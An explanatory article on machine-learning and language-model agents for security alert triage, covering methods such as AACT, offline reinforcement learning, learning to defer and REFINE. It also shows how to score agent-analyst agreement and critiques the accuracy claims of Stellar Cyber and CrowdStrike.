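The training data then includes the situations that follow from the agent's mistakes, along with an expert's way out of them. In one experiment, an algorithm learned to steer a kart in a racing game from images and a person's steering. When it learned only from the person's driving, it didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each of which added one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off the track. In another experiment, the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. and always jumped well before an obstacle. An algorithm that learned only from the program's play often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of getting past one from that position.

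With enough rounds, the extra cost under DAgger is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the agent reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can quickly repair the damage, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. But u can also grow with T, and then DAgger may bring no improvement. For example, a useless log search wastes only a minute, but wiping the laptop before anyone has copied its memory destroys evidence that no expert can recover, which hampers the rest of the investigation.

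A silent shadow suits part of this method well. An agent with read-only tools can search the logs in its own way on live cases, and an analyst can later mark where it went wrong and what it should have looked up instead. This is extra work for the analyst, who has to do it after closing the case so that the two verdicts stay independent. The agent also can't isolate a laptop during a shadow run, so it never reaches the situations that follow from isolating one.

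### Classifiers trained on triage actions

Most triage agents make a single decision per alert, which avoids compounding error. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier developed at Sophos, a security company that monitors alerts for many client organisations. The classifier is based on the assumption that analysts will probably treat an alert as they treated similar ones before.

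Each alert lists the detector and rule that raised it, a severity, the client, and the accounts, machines or programs involved. The software first sorts alerts into categories by detector and rule. Alerts from other vendors' products often lack that information, so the software sorts them by the alert's title, with names and addresses removed. Six months of data produced 4,002 categories. Two alerts count as similar if they belong to the same category, or if they come from the same client and share an account, machine or other entity.

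The classifier's main inputs summarise what analysts did with similar alerts, recently and over a longer period. Suppose a rule for unusual sign-ins nearly always produces false alarms, but analysts have investigated four of the last five alerts about an accountant's account. The next sign-in alert for that account looks harmless given the rule's long history but serious given the recent investigations, and the classifier learns from past cases how to weigh the two. It also uses the alert's rarity and fixed details such as severity.

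AACT's classifier uses analysts' recent decisions on alerts involving an internet address, rather than memorising the address itself. An address may belong to an attacker this week and to a harmless customer next month, so a classifier that memorised it would soon be out of date. Because AACT's input changes when analysts' decisions change, Sophos doesn't need to retrain the classifier often.

The classifier learns to predict whether an analyst will add an alert to an investigation. Sophos immediately labels any alert left out of an investigation as benign, so in much of the training data "benign" means that an analyst saw no reason to look further. For each new alert, the classifier scores each possible action. If the score for "malicious" is below a threshold, the system can close the alert before it reaches the analysts' queue. It ranks the other alerts for the analysts and uses their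 decisions in the inputs for later alerts.

Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the dataset's 1,202,868 alerts, or 13.5 percent. Turcotte and colleagues also report on six months of live use in a managed SOC, where AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts, closed 61 percent of them automatically and had a false-negative rate of 1.36 percent. That rate usually means the share of alerts needing investigation that the system wrongly closed. If live alerts needed investigation as often as those in the dataset, the system would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts in six months. How serious that is depends on how many of them were attacks, which the false-negative rate doesn't measure.

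Automatic closure also affects later learning. When AACT closes an alert, no analyst decides on it, so a routinely closed category would provide fewer recent analyst decisions to learn from unless the company kept sending some alerts in that category to analysts.

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, described in 2024, learned from the grades that customers' analysts assign to incidents, which are groups of related alerts. An analyst can grade an incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive, meaning activity that really was suspicious but that the organisation expected. The system worked in advisory mode. For a new incident, it recommended a grade, showed similar past incidents and suggested containment steps. Microsoft also published GUIDE, a dataset of about a million graded incidents from its customers.

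Pooling grades from many organisations helps with rare alerts, because a customer that has never seen an attack can benefit from the decisions of others that have. But whether an alert is a benign positive depends, by definition, on what the organisation expects. At the university where Banstola and colleagues worked, analysts treated a student's tunnel as ordinary, while a bank might escalate the same tunnel every time. AACT addresses this by calculating its inputs both for each client and across all clients.

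### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the highest reward, a number that the designer's formula assigns to each outcome. The agent ordinarily learns by trying actions and seeing what happens, which would be reckless with live security alerts. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a log of analysts' past decisions instead. In principle, it could do better than those analysts, because the reward need not depend on matching them.

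Ghifiardi and Rachman trained a policy of this kind on 559,792 alerts from 270 days at the telecoms operator. They tested it on 74,909 alerts from the next 90 days. Analysts had judged all of the test alerts and considered about half of them threats. A separate model converted each alert into a list of 128 numbers, from which the policy selected one of four actions, including escalating and containing. They treated each alert as a separate one-step problem. The reward formula gave threat coverage a weight of 60 percent, and speed and false positives 20 percent each.

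Their main measure is the share of escalated alerts that were benign, since these waste analysts' time. They group alerts with identical values on seven simple features into clusters, and the 74,909 test alerts fall into only 503 clusters. They report a share of zero for the policy's 32 highest-ranked clusters, compared with 0.7 and 4.1 percent for two anomaly detectors, which look for unusual alerts without learning from past decisions.

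The policy did far worse on individual alerts. Among the 10,487 alerts it ranked highest, 49.7 percent were threats, about the same as in a random selection. Its AUROC was 0.488, slightly below chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman argue that the alert-level figures are misleading because many alerts have tied scores and because they trained the policy on a reward rather than on the verdicts. However, their own follow-up study gives a reason to distrust the figure of zero. Of 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 clusters, excluding any already in the set drawn from one of the detectors, only 43.3 percent were threats. A SOC that escalated all 3,027 would send its analysts more benign alerts than threats, so the figure of zero should not be read as a saving in analysts' time.

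The study also shows how hard it is to keep earlier human decisions out of a reward. In the first stage of training, the reward depended partly on the category that the operator's alert-management system had assigned to each alert. On the test alerts, that category alone predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that people may have tuned the category rules using past verdicts, and recommend an audit before any live use. A reward based on what later happened, such as whether an intruder turned up on the machine, would avoid some of this dependence, but companies often lack that information for alerts they closed.

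### Deferring to an analyst

AACT passes an alert to a person when the alert's score isn't low enough to close it. A method called learning to defer also takes into account how well the person is likely to do. The agent learns what to decide and, at the same time, when to hand the case over.

Let m(x) be the probability that the agent makes a mistake on case x, h(x) the probability that the analyst does, and c the cost of the analyst's time as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Keeping the case has an expected cost of m(x), and handing it over costs h(x) + c. The agent should therefore defer when:

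m(x) > h(x) + c

In an invented example, c is 0.02, and the agent errs on 10 percent of sign-ins by payroll staff while analysts err on 3 percent. The expected loss is 0.05 if the agent hands these sign-ins over and 0.10 if it keeps them, so it should defer. For long, garbled scripts, the agent also errs on 10 percent, but tired analysts err on 15 percent. Handing these over would raise the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.17, so the agent should keep them. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat both groups the same way.

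To estimate h(x), a company has to know when its analysts were wrong, and their dispositions don't show this. If the company treats the dispositions as the correct answers, the analysts are right by definition and h(x) is zero everywhere. The rule then becomes m(x) > c, an ordinary confidence threshold. Learning to defer is worth the trouble only where the company can find out independently what the cases really were.

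In 2025, Jalalvand and colleagues applied the idea to alert ranking with Learning to Defer with Human Feedback, which uses analysts' feedback to improve the agent's choice of when to defer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey with 87 core studies, includes this method. The survey finds that few of those studies have evidence from production or the field, so for most of these designs nobody knows how well laboratory results carry over to a working SOC.

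### REFINE: a policy written as text

A language model can follow a decision policy written in ordinary sentences. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), from Baidu and East China Normal University, describes a method that also uses a language model to write the policy. The method produces a document called a skill, which another run of the model reads before it triages an alert, and leaves the model unchanged. The skill contains a few core principles, a step-by-step strategy, lessons from past cases, rules for unusual cases, and instructions on when to use tools such as an asset database or a threat-intelligence service.

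Each skill covers one type of alert. The goal is to find the skill S that achieves the highest accuracy without missing a threat in the learning set:

maximise Accuracy(S) subject to Recall(S) = 1.0

In REFINE, an alert counts as a threat if the company's analysts escalated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect one organisation's standards and tolerance for risk. A recall of 1.0 therefore means that the agent escalated every alert the analysts escalated. At that recall, higher accuracy means that it closed more of the alerts they closed.

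#### How the skill improves

The model first reads all 100 alerts in the learning set, with the analysts' dispositions, and writes an initial skill. The software then selects a group of five alerts, giving priority to missed threats, then to benign alerts that the agent wrongly escalated. After the agent triages the group with the current skill, the model reads the agent's reasoning alongside the correct answers and revises the skill. This can happen up to three times per group. The software accepts a revision only if recall on the group doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy rises.

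If a skill reaches full recall on its five alerts, the software tests it on all 100. The software keeps a varied pool of skills to revise further, including some that miss a threat, because one more edit may fix them. At the end, it selects the most accurate skill with a recall of exactly 1.0 on the learning set. If no skill qualifies, REFINE deploys nothing and people continue to triage those alerts.

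Chen and colleagues trace one run on alerts about programs that access stored Windows credentials. The learning set contained only eight threats, alongside 92 benign alerts. The initial skill caught every threat but wrongly escalated 44 benign alerts, for an accuracy of 0.56. The first revision added a rule for dismissing alerts about trusted local software, which raised accuracy to 0.86 but caused the skill to miss two threats. Two further revisions were perfect on their groups of five but had an accuracy of about 0.2 on the full set. The search went back to the initial skill and eventually reached an accuracy of 0.94, still missing one threat. That threat involved software with a valid digital signature but no information about its identity. The final skill had stricter conditions for trusting such software and caught all eight threats, with an accuracy of 0.91.

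A method that maximised accuracy alone would have selected the version at 0.94. Chen and colleagues also considered subtracting a penalty for each missed threat, but argue that no penalty would work well because a single edit can make recall drop sharply, for instance from 1.0 to 0.75. The drops are sharp partly because there are only eight threats, so each miss lowers recall by 0.125.

#### Results on later alerts

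Chen and colleagues tested the final skills on 150 alerts per type, all from a later period than the learning set. They used the DeepSeek-V3.2 model and averaged the results over three runs. The share of benign alerts closed in the table is calculated from their accuracy and recall figures.

| Alert type | Threats among 100 learning alerts | Threats among 150 later alerts | Recall, later | Accuracy, later | Benign alerts closed, later |
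|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 50 | 66 | 1.000 | 0.630 | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a machine | 40 | 60 | 0.807 | 0.777 | 76% |
| Access to stored credentials | 8 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 98% |

Recall stayed at 1.0 for three of the four types, though one of these had only five threats in the later period. For suspicious programs, the agent missed about 12 of 60 threats, even though the skill had caught all 40 in the learning set. Chen and colleagues note that a recall of 1.0 on past alerts does not guarantee the same on future ones.

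Comparing the agent with the same model without any skill shows how much the learning contributed. On alerts about suspicious programs, the model's recall was 0.773 without the skill. With it, the model found only about two more of the 60 threats and closed a few more benign alerts. On alerts about contact with an attacker's server, the model found all five threats even without the skill, and the skill helped it close more benign alerts. The clearest gain in safety was on stored credentials, where recall rose from 0.827 to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 0.547 to 0.537, so the agent caught more threats without saving the analysts any more work.

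The recall requirement appears to help compared with other ways of rewriting instructions. Chen and colleagues tested two existing methods, GEPA and ACE, which improve a model's instructions through repeated self-criticism but don't require full recall. On suspicious programs, ACE reached an accuracy of 0.987 in the learning set, compared with REFINE's 0.763, but found only 58 percent of the later threats. GEPA found 49 percent. Both did worse than the model with no learned instructions, which suggests that they had fitted their rules too closely to the 100 examples. Even the ACE versions with full recall in the learning set found only 57.5 percent of the later threats.

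All these sets contained a far higher share of threats than a normal day's alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, a random sample of 100 alerts would probably contain no threats for the model to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore selected threats preferentially for both the learning and the test sets. As a result, the accuracy figures can't be used to predict how accurate the model would be on a whole queue.

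#### When the skill goes out of date

The credentials skill lost more accuracy over time than any other, falling from 0.907 in the learning set to 0.537 later. The same detection rule produced nearly all the alerts in both periods, but the company's software had changed. About 88 percent of the later benign alerts came from programs absent from the learning set, such as new security tools and applications used by new employees. The skill correctly dismissed 87.5 percent of benign alerts from familiar programs but 47.4 percent of those from unfamiliar ones. It usually erred by escalating, which is safer than dismissing a threat. On suspicious programs, however, the agent wrongly dismissed threats, so a company can't assume that an outdated skill will err on the safe side.

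REFINE has two triggers for learning a new skill after deployment:

- People check a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. A single missed threat starts the learning process again immediately.
- The software monitors accuracy and starts again when it falls significantly, for example by more than two standard deviations from its recent average.

After either trigger, the method takes a new learning set from the most recent period and writes a skill from scratch, without carrying over the old examples. In an example from Chen and colleagues, analysts used to escalate a sign of attack but can now dismiss it because the company blocks that attack at the edge of its network. The agent would learn from an old example to keep escalating it. However, starting from scratch may lose a lesson about a rare attack that doesn't appear in the recent period.

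Chen and colleagues describe these triggers but did not test them in operation. How well the first one works depends on how many closed alerts people check. If the agent wrongly closes 12 threats, its average for suspicious programs, and people check a random 5 percent of closures, the chance that they find at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The second trigger has a similar weakness, because once the agent closes alerts by itself, the company knows its accuracy only for the alerts a person still examines. A new learning set also needs human decisions. If the agent's own closures entered it as correct answers, the next skill would learn to repeat them.

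### What each design needs and how it handles a new case

| Design | What it needs | How readable the policy is | What happens with a new kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | A large history of triage actions and reliable categories | Analysts can see how people treated similar alerts, but the weighing happens inside the classifier | It relies on severity, rarity and any history of the same account or machine |
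| Ghifiardi and Rachman's policy | A large log of alerts and a reward formula | People can read the reward formula but not the network's rules | It still selects one of its four actions |
| Learning to defer | Past decisions, plus cases where the company knows the truth | It depends on the model underneath | It hands the case over if it estimates a high chance of error |
| REFINE | About 100 labelled alerts per type and a capable language model with tools | People can read and edit the skill | A new alert type goes to people, and a new variant of a known type goes through the existing skill |

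The difference in data may decide which method a small company uses. It could collect 100 alerts of a common type within weeks, but finding enough threats among alerts of that type might take years. A large provider such as Sophos already has over a million triage actions and gets new ones every day. REFINE also has to run a large language model with tools on every alert, which is slower and more expensive than calculating a score.

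A readable policy lets people object to a rule before it causes harm. For example, if a rule lets the agent dismiss alerts about signed software from a known vendor, an analyst can point out that attackers sometimes steal signing certificates. REFINE's skills were 4,100 to 7,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which is short enough to read in full, while ACE's instructions were 18,000 to 58,000 tokens long. But Chen and colleagues caution that the agent may not follow a skill's rules as intended, so reading the skill can't replace checking the agent's verdicts.

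A readable skill may also make past decisions look more consistent than they were. When two similar alerts have different dispositions, REFINE instructs the model to look for the condition that explains the difference and write it into the skill. This can recover a real but unwritten rule, for example if one of two Lisbon sign-ins was riskier because it involved the payroll account. But the model may also invent a plausible rule when the decisions differed only because one analyst was in a hurry.

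Wei and colleagues warn that purely statistical triage models can break down when they meet new patterns. Some new cases are easy to recognise. If the company installs a detector for malicious browser extensions, its alerts belong to a category with no history, and the company can send them all to analysts until one builds up. New cases that resemble old ones are more dangerous. Suppose an intruder takes over the remote-support program that the company's helpdesk uses every day. Analysts have correctly closed hundreds of alerts about that program. AACT's long-term history would count towards closing the next one, a deferral rule would estimate a low chance of error, and a written skill might list the program as trusted. A fact outside the alert may reveal the attack, for instance that nobody at the helpdesk was working at that hour. An agent will look for that fact only if its designers gave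 it access to the staff rota and it has a reason to check, either from its past cases or from its instructions.

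## Scoring agreement between agent and analysts

After a few weeks in learning mode, a company has a list of cases, each with a verdict from the agent and one from an analyst. If the company summarises the list only by its agreement rate, a useless agent can look better than a useful one.

### Two agents and 1,000 alerts

Suppose analysts triage 1,000 alerts, closing 970 and escalating 30, while two agents run on the same alerts in a silent shadow. Agent A closes everything. Agent B closes 940 of the alerts the analysts closed and escalates 27 of the 30 they escalated:

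| | Analysts closed | Analysts escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B closed | 940 | 3 | 943 |
| Agent B escalated | 30 | 27 | 57 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Agent A matches only the 970 closures, so its agreement rate is 97.0 percent. Agent B matches 940 + 27 = 967 verdicts, or 96.7 percent. Agent A scores slightly higher, although the company could get the same result by discarding every alert unread.

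The difference between the agents shows up in the column of escalated alerts. Agent B matched 27 of those 30, or 90 percent, and Agent A matched none. Agent B's row of escalations shows what this costs: analysts had closed 30 of the 57 alerts it escalated, so by their standards more than half of its escalations were unnecessary. (Some of those 30 may have been attacks that the analysts missed, but comparing verdicts can't reveal that.)

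### Cohen's kappa and rare escalations

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects the agreement rate for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate. The expected rate, pₑ, is what the two parties would reach if each kept its own mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. For Agent B:

pₑ = 0.970 × 0.943 + 0.030 × 0.057 ≈ 0.916

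κ = (0.967 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916) ≈ 0.61

Agent A always closes, so its pₑ is 0.970 × 1 + 0.030 × 0 = 0.970. Because that equals its observed agreement rate, its kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

Kappa ranks these two agents correctly, but it has a weakness of its own, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). When one verdict is rare, pₑ is already close to 1, and a few disagreements can pull kappa down a long way. Suppose Agent B moves to other queues and behaves exactly as before, matching 90 percent of escalations and 96.9 percent of closures:

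| Share of alerts that analysts escalate | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3% | 96.7% | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 0.3% | 96.9% | 0.14 | 0.97 |

The low kappa in the last row reflects real disagreement. Out of 10,000 alerts in that queue, Agent B would match 27 of the analysts' escalations and escalate another 308 alerts that they had closed. It may still be well worth having, because it reduces 10,000 alerts to 335 and keeps nine tenths of the analysts' escalations. A company that requires a kappa of 0.6 in every queue would reject Agent B in this one but accept it in a queue where threats are common.

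The last column shows AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed to avoid this problem. Gwet's reasoning is that two raters don't guess on every case, only on those that are hard to classify. If π is the average of the two parties' escalation rates, chance agreement on two verdicts becomes:

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1's chance-agreement term, pₑ, is small when escalations are rare, whereas kappa's is large. The two formulas are otherwise the same. For Agent B in the original queue, π is (0.057 + 0.030) / 2 = 0.0435, pₑ is 0.083 and AC1 is 0.964.

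Agent A, which closes everything, scores 0.969 on AC1 and ranks first again, because AC1 counts nearly all of the matching closures as genuine agreement. That is reasonable for two doctors who both examine every patient and seldom find the disease, but it makes AC1 a poor test of whether a new agent can recognise a threat at all.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy, in a companion paper, was to report agreement separately for each verdict. For escalations, agreement is twice the number of shared escalations divided by both parties' total escalations, which gives 2 × 27 / (57 + 30) = 0.62 for Agent B and 0 for Agent A. For closures, both agents score about 0.98. It is simplest for a company to ask a vendor for the four counts, since anyone can calculate all these measures from them.

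### Scores by alert class

Agent B's 90 percent could also hide a bad result for one kind of alert. Suppose the same 1,000 alerts break down as follows:

| Alert class | Alerts | Agreement rate | Escalations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual sign-in | 600 | 97.0% | 6 of 6 |
| Suspicious program | 350 | 96.9% | 14 of 14 |
| Access to stored credentials | 50 | 92.0% | 7 of 10 |

All three missed escalations involved stored credentials, which an intruder can use to reach other machines. Only 50 alerts were about stored credentials, so the lower agreement rate on them barely affects the overall rate. A company could let this agent close sign-in alerts but not credential alerts.

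Splitting the results by class leaves few escalations in each. If the agent matches the analysts on 7 out of 10, its long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. Repeated alerts, like those at the telecoms operator that Ghifiardi and Rachman studied, provide less evidence than the same number of distinct alerts. An agent that handles one correctly will probably handle hundreds of near-copies correctly too, which raises its agreement rate without showing any further skill.

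### What a disagreement costs

The agreement rate treats every disagreement alike. To change that, the company can count each unnecessary escalation as 1 and each escalation the agent failed to match as w, a weight that reflects how much worse a missed threat would be:

| Policy | Analysts' escalations closed | Analysts' closures escalated | Cost, w = 1 | Cost, w = 10 | Cost, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
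| Agent A | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Agent B | 3 | 30 | 33 | 60 | 180 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 970 | 970 | 970 | 970 |

With w = 1, the ranking is the same as for the agreement rate. Agent B scores better than Agent A once w exceeds about 1.1, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate of w to choose between them. Escalating everything is a useful comparison, because an agent that scores worse than that is worse than having no agent, as Agent A is at w = 50.

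The weight can vary from case to case. Closing an alert about the payment server might count 200, and closing the same alert about a test machine might count 5. The company should set these weights before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to choose weights that favour the agent it has already bought.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) counted each missed attack as 10 false alarms when they tested classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic labelled as benign or malicious. Under that weighting, an alert should be escalated when the probability of attack is above about 9 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, one classifier missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms, for a weighted total of 286,034. After they corrected its probabilities and lowered the threshold to 9 percent, it missed 77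 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms, for a weighted total of 18,777.

The test used fixed rules in place of analysts, and its benchmark contains tens of thousands of attacks, far more than a SOC's queue would. Savings of this size therefore can't be expected elsewhere. The result still illustrates how far a threshold of 50 percent, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, can be from the one that saves the most.

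### "Needs review" and coverage

Many agents can also decline to decide. Suppose Agent C closes 400 of the 1,000 alerts and marks the other 600 "needs review". Analysts closed 398 of the 400 and escalated two. Of the 600, they closed 572 and escalated 28. Agent C's agreement rate then depends on how the company counts "needs review":

| Treatment of "needs review" | Matches | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
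| Leave those alerts out | 398 of 400 | 99.5% |
| Count it as an escalation | 426 of 1,000 | 42.6% |
| Count it as a disagreement | 398 of 1,000 | 39.8% |

The 99.5 percent agreement rate is legitimate if the company also reports coverage, the share of cases the agent decided, which is 40 percent here. Coverage matters because an agent can reach almost any agreement rate by deciding only the easiest cases. Plotting agreement against coverage at several confidence thresholds shows how agreement changes with coverage and lets a company compare two agents at the same coverage.

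Agent C may be useful, since it could spare the analysts 400 alerts. However, a rule that closed the same 400 alerts without reading them would also score 99.5 percent. The only skill involved is choosing which alerts to leave to the analysts, and there is no evidence that the agent can recognise a threat.

The agent should decline to decide when the probability of an attack is close to its escalation threshold, which may not be near 50 percent. Chowdhury and Tanvir's system has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45 and 55 percent. The rule has no effect at their threshold of 9 percent, because the system already escalates every alert in that range. A band from 5 to 15 percent would cover the alerts where a small error in the estimate could change the decision.

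### Agreement on the response

If the agent will eventually act, a matching verdict isn't enough. Suppose a program starts encrypting files on the finance department's shared server. It runs on the accountant's laptop, which has the server's folders open over the network. Analyst and agent both call the alert malicious, then choose different responses:

| | Analyst | Agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
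| Verdict | Malicious | Malicious | Yes |
| Action | Isolate a machine | Isolate a machine | Yes |
| Target | Accountant's laptop | File server | No |
| Scope | Until a colleague has examined it | Four hours | No |
| Reason | The program runs on the laptop | The damaged files are on the server | No |

A score based on verdicts counts this case as a success. The agent's response would protect the remaining files for four hours, but it would also cut off everyone else in finance and leave the laptop connected, so the program could look for other servers.

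A stricter score counts a match only if the verdict, action, target and scope all agree. Suppose analysts took a response action in 20 of the 27 cases that both they and Agent B escalated. The agent might propose the same action in 16 of these cases, with the same target in 13 and the same target and scope in 10. It would then score 50 percent on the full response, despite 90 percent agreement on escalations.

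Some differences in scope don't matter, such as isolating a laptop for four hours instead of five, so the company needs to decide in advance how much difference it will tolerate. When a response has several targets, the company should count the targets the agent missed separately from those it added. If an analyst disables two compromised accounts and the agent would disable those two and three more, the agent misses neither compromised account but would lock out three colleagues.

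Reasons are harder to score because two people can describe the same reason in different words. A short list of reason codes helps, and so does having someone compare a sample of the explanations side by side. Scoring reasons is worthwhile because an agent that agrees with an analyst for the wrong reason may not keep agreeing. For example, an analyst might close an alert because the finance department confirmed the new invoicing add-in, while the agent closes it because the website involved isn't on a blocklist. The agent would then close alerts about other unlisted websites too, including one that an attacker registered that morning.

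A system can easily reach high agreement with analysts through crude reasoning, as an experiment at the security company CrowdStrike shows. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find the best instructions for a language model that classifies alerts. When the search rewarded only agreement with analysts' labels, agreement reached about 87.5 percent, but the instructions consisted of rigid cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the program's prevalence score was 70 or higher. The team then had another model grade the instructions on qualities such as how many kinds of evidence they used, and rewarded the lowest grade multiplied by the accuracy. The resulting instructions were only 72.0 percent accurate. The team accepted the loss because it considered the cut-offs brittle and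 of little help to analysts, and it recovered the accuracy in later training.

### Whether 90 percent confidence means nine in ten

A company that wants the agent to act only when it is confident has to know what its confidence scores are worth. An agent is calibrated if its verdicts with a stated confidence of 90 percent match the analysts' about nine times in ten, those with 70 percent about seven times in ten, and so on. To check, the company sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its actual agreement rate. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

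Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k, N the total, aₖ the group's agreement rate and cₖ its average stated confidence.

A small overall calibration error can hide large errors for individual verdicts. Suppose Agent B states a confidence of 97 percent for every verdict. Its agreement rate is 96.7 percent, so the calibration error is 0.3 percentage points. But 99.7 percent of its closures match the analysts' and only 47 percent of its escalations do. The stated confidence is therefore 2.7 points too low for closures and 50 points too high for escalations. The company should check calibration separately for each verdict and, where it has enough cases, each alert class.

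When a language model reasons before giving a verdict, the probability it assigns to the word "benign" or "malicious" is close to 1 whether or not the verdict is right, because the reasoning already supports that verdict. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, the calibrator, to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict matches the analysts' label. Without this training, the calibrator's scores clustered around 0.73, and no threshold let the system close any alerts at the precision the analysts wanted.

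That precision was 98 percent: the SOC's analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closure if at least 98 of every 100 closed alerts were benign. The team set the threshold on two weeks of alerts, then tested the system on 42,686 alerts from the following week. For comparison, it also tested a model trained to give a verdict without any reasoning:

| System | Closed alerts that were benign, two weeks used to set the threshold | Closed alerts that were benign, following week | Benign alerts closed, following week |
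|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning and calibrator | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

In the following week, analysts labeled as malicious about 9 of every 100 alerts the reasoning system would have closed, instead of the intended 2. Khanna and colleagues attribute the higher rate to a change in the alerts and recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

The paper's results for a sample of 1,000 alerts from the test week imply that analysts had labelled about 39 percent of them benign. If the whole week had the same mix, the reasoning system would have closed roughly 10,800 benign alerts and 1,100 malicious ones, while the simpler model would have closed about 3,600 benign alerts and 60 malicious ones. The reasoning system would thus have closed three times as many benign alerts but about 17 times as many malicious ones, so whether it is the better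 system depends on w.

### Stellar Cyber's 99.7 percent

Stellar Cyber sells a security platform with an agent that triages alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour in Stellar Cyber's agentic auto triage trials*, the company tested the agent in customers' environments for 124 days. The agent evaluated 138,475 alerts, closed 8,047 as false positives and escalated 1,875 as threats. People and the agent reached the same verdict 99.7 percent of the time. Stellar Cyber measured this itself and says its figures come from the reports it gave customers at the end of their trials.

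The article describes the 8,047 closures as 64 percent of the verdicts the agent issued, which implies about 12,570 verdicts, or 9 percent of the 138,475 alerts evaluated. Stellar Cyber's press release applies the 64 percent to all the alerts, which would mean about 88,600 closures, eleven times the number in the article. A heading in the same release describes the 64 percent as the share of false positives closed, but only the article's description fits the counts.

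Coverage of 9 percent would be consistent with the product's default settings. According to Stellar Cyber's documentation page *Alert Auto Triage*, the agent automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher, and at most 560 a day. The trials may have used other settings.

Neither the article nor the release gives the denominator of the 99.7 percent. The table shows what the figure would mean for three possible denominators. The last column assumes that analysts considered about as many alerts to be threats as the agent did, and that "informational" counts as benign:

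| Denominator | Cases | Disagreements | Score for always answering "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts evaluated | 138,475 | About 415 | 98.6% |
| All verdicts issued | About 12,570 | About 38 | 85% |
| Closures and escalations only | 9,922 | About 30 | 81% |

The agent scores higher than the constant answer under all three assumptions, so the rarity of threats alone doesn't explain its score. How serious the disagreements are depends on whether the agent or the analysts saw a threat. If all 415 were threats that the agent failed to escalate, and the analysts agreed with its 1,875 escalations, it missed 18 percent of what the analysts considered threats. If there were 38 such threats, it missed at most 2 percent.

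The larger doubt is that the analysts may not have decided independently. According to the product's documentation, they see the agent's verdict and findings, and can confirm or override the verdict. If the trials worked the same way, the 99.7 percent agreement was measured in advisory mode, and Bono's experiment suggests that such figures are too high, especially for alerts the agent calls benign. The figure would be weaker still if the company counted every verdict that nobody overrode as an agreement, because it would then include wrongly closed alerts that no analyst opened. The documentation recommends that analysts prioritise alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, though it also recommends regular review of false positives.

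Stellar Cyber still wants people involved despite the figure. Lisa Liu, its communications manager, told Help Net Security that human review remains "the playbook for the foreseeable future" because a single missed call could grow into a disastrous incident.

### CrowdStrike's 98 percent

Charlotte AI Detection Triage is CrowdStrike's agent for triaging alerts. When it went on general sale in February 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the agent matched the triage decisions of Falcon Complete, the company's team of analysts who monitor customers' systems, more than 98 percent of the time. In a press release the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) called this "over 98% accuracy" and explained in a footnote that accuracy means matching the Falcon Complete team's decisions. A customer who doesn't read the footnote could easily take the figure for the share of verdicts that were right.

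Neither announcement gives the number of alerts, the share that were threats or the number on which the agent was unsure. Without the share of threats, nobody can calculate what an agent would have scored by giving every alert the same answer. Always answering "benign" would score 98 percent if 2 percent of the alerts were threats, but 39 percent on a mix like the one in Khanna and colleagues' sample.

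CrowdStrike trained the agent on millions of triage decisions, including years of Falcon Complete's own. The figure therefore measures how well the agent reproduces the judgement of one experienced team. Another company's analysts may tolerate more risk or know things about their network that Falcon Complete does not. A customer would need to run its own comparison to find out how often the agent agrees with its analysts.

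In December, CrowdStrike (2025) repeated the figure for a wider range of alerts, covering user identities and cloud services as well as individual machines. It also described how Falcon Complete's analysts review the agent's output in their daily work and how those reviews become training data. The reviews are a sensible way to find mistakes, but they can't also serve as an independent test because the analysts had seen the agent's verdict. CrowdStrike says it tests the agent against the team's decisions but doesn't specify whether the analysts made those decisions before seeing the agent's output.

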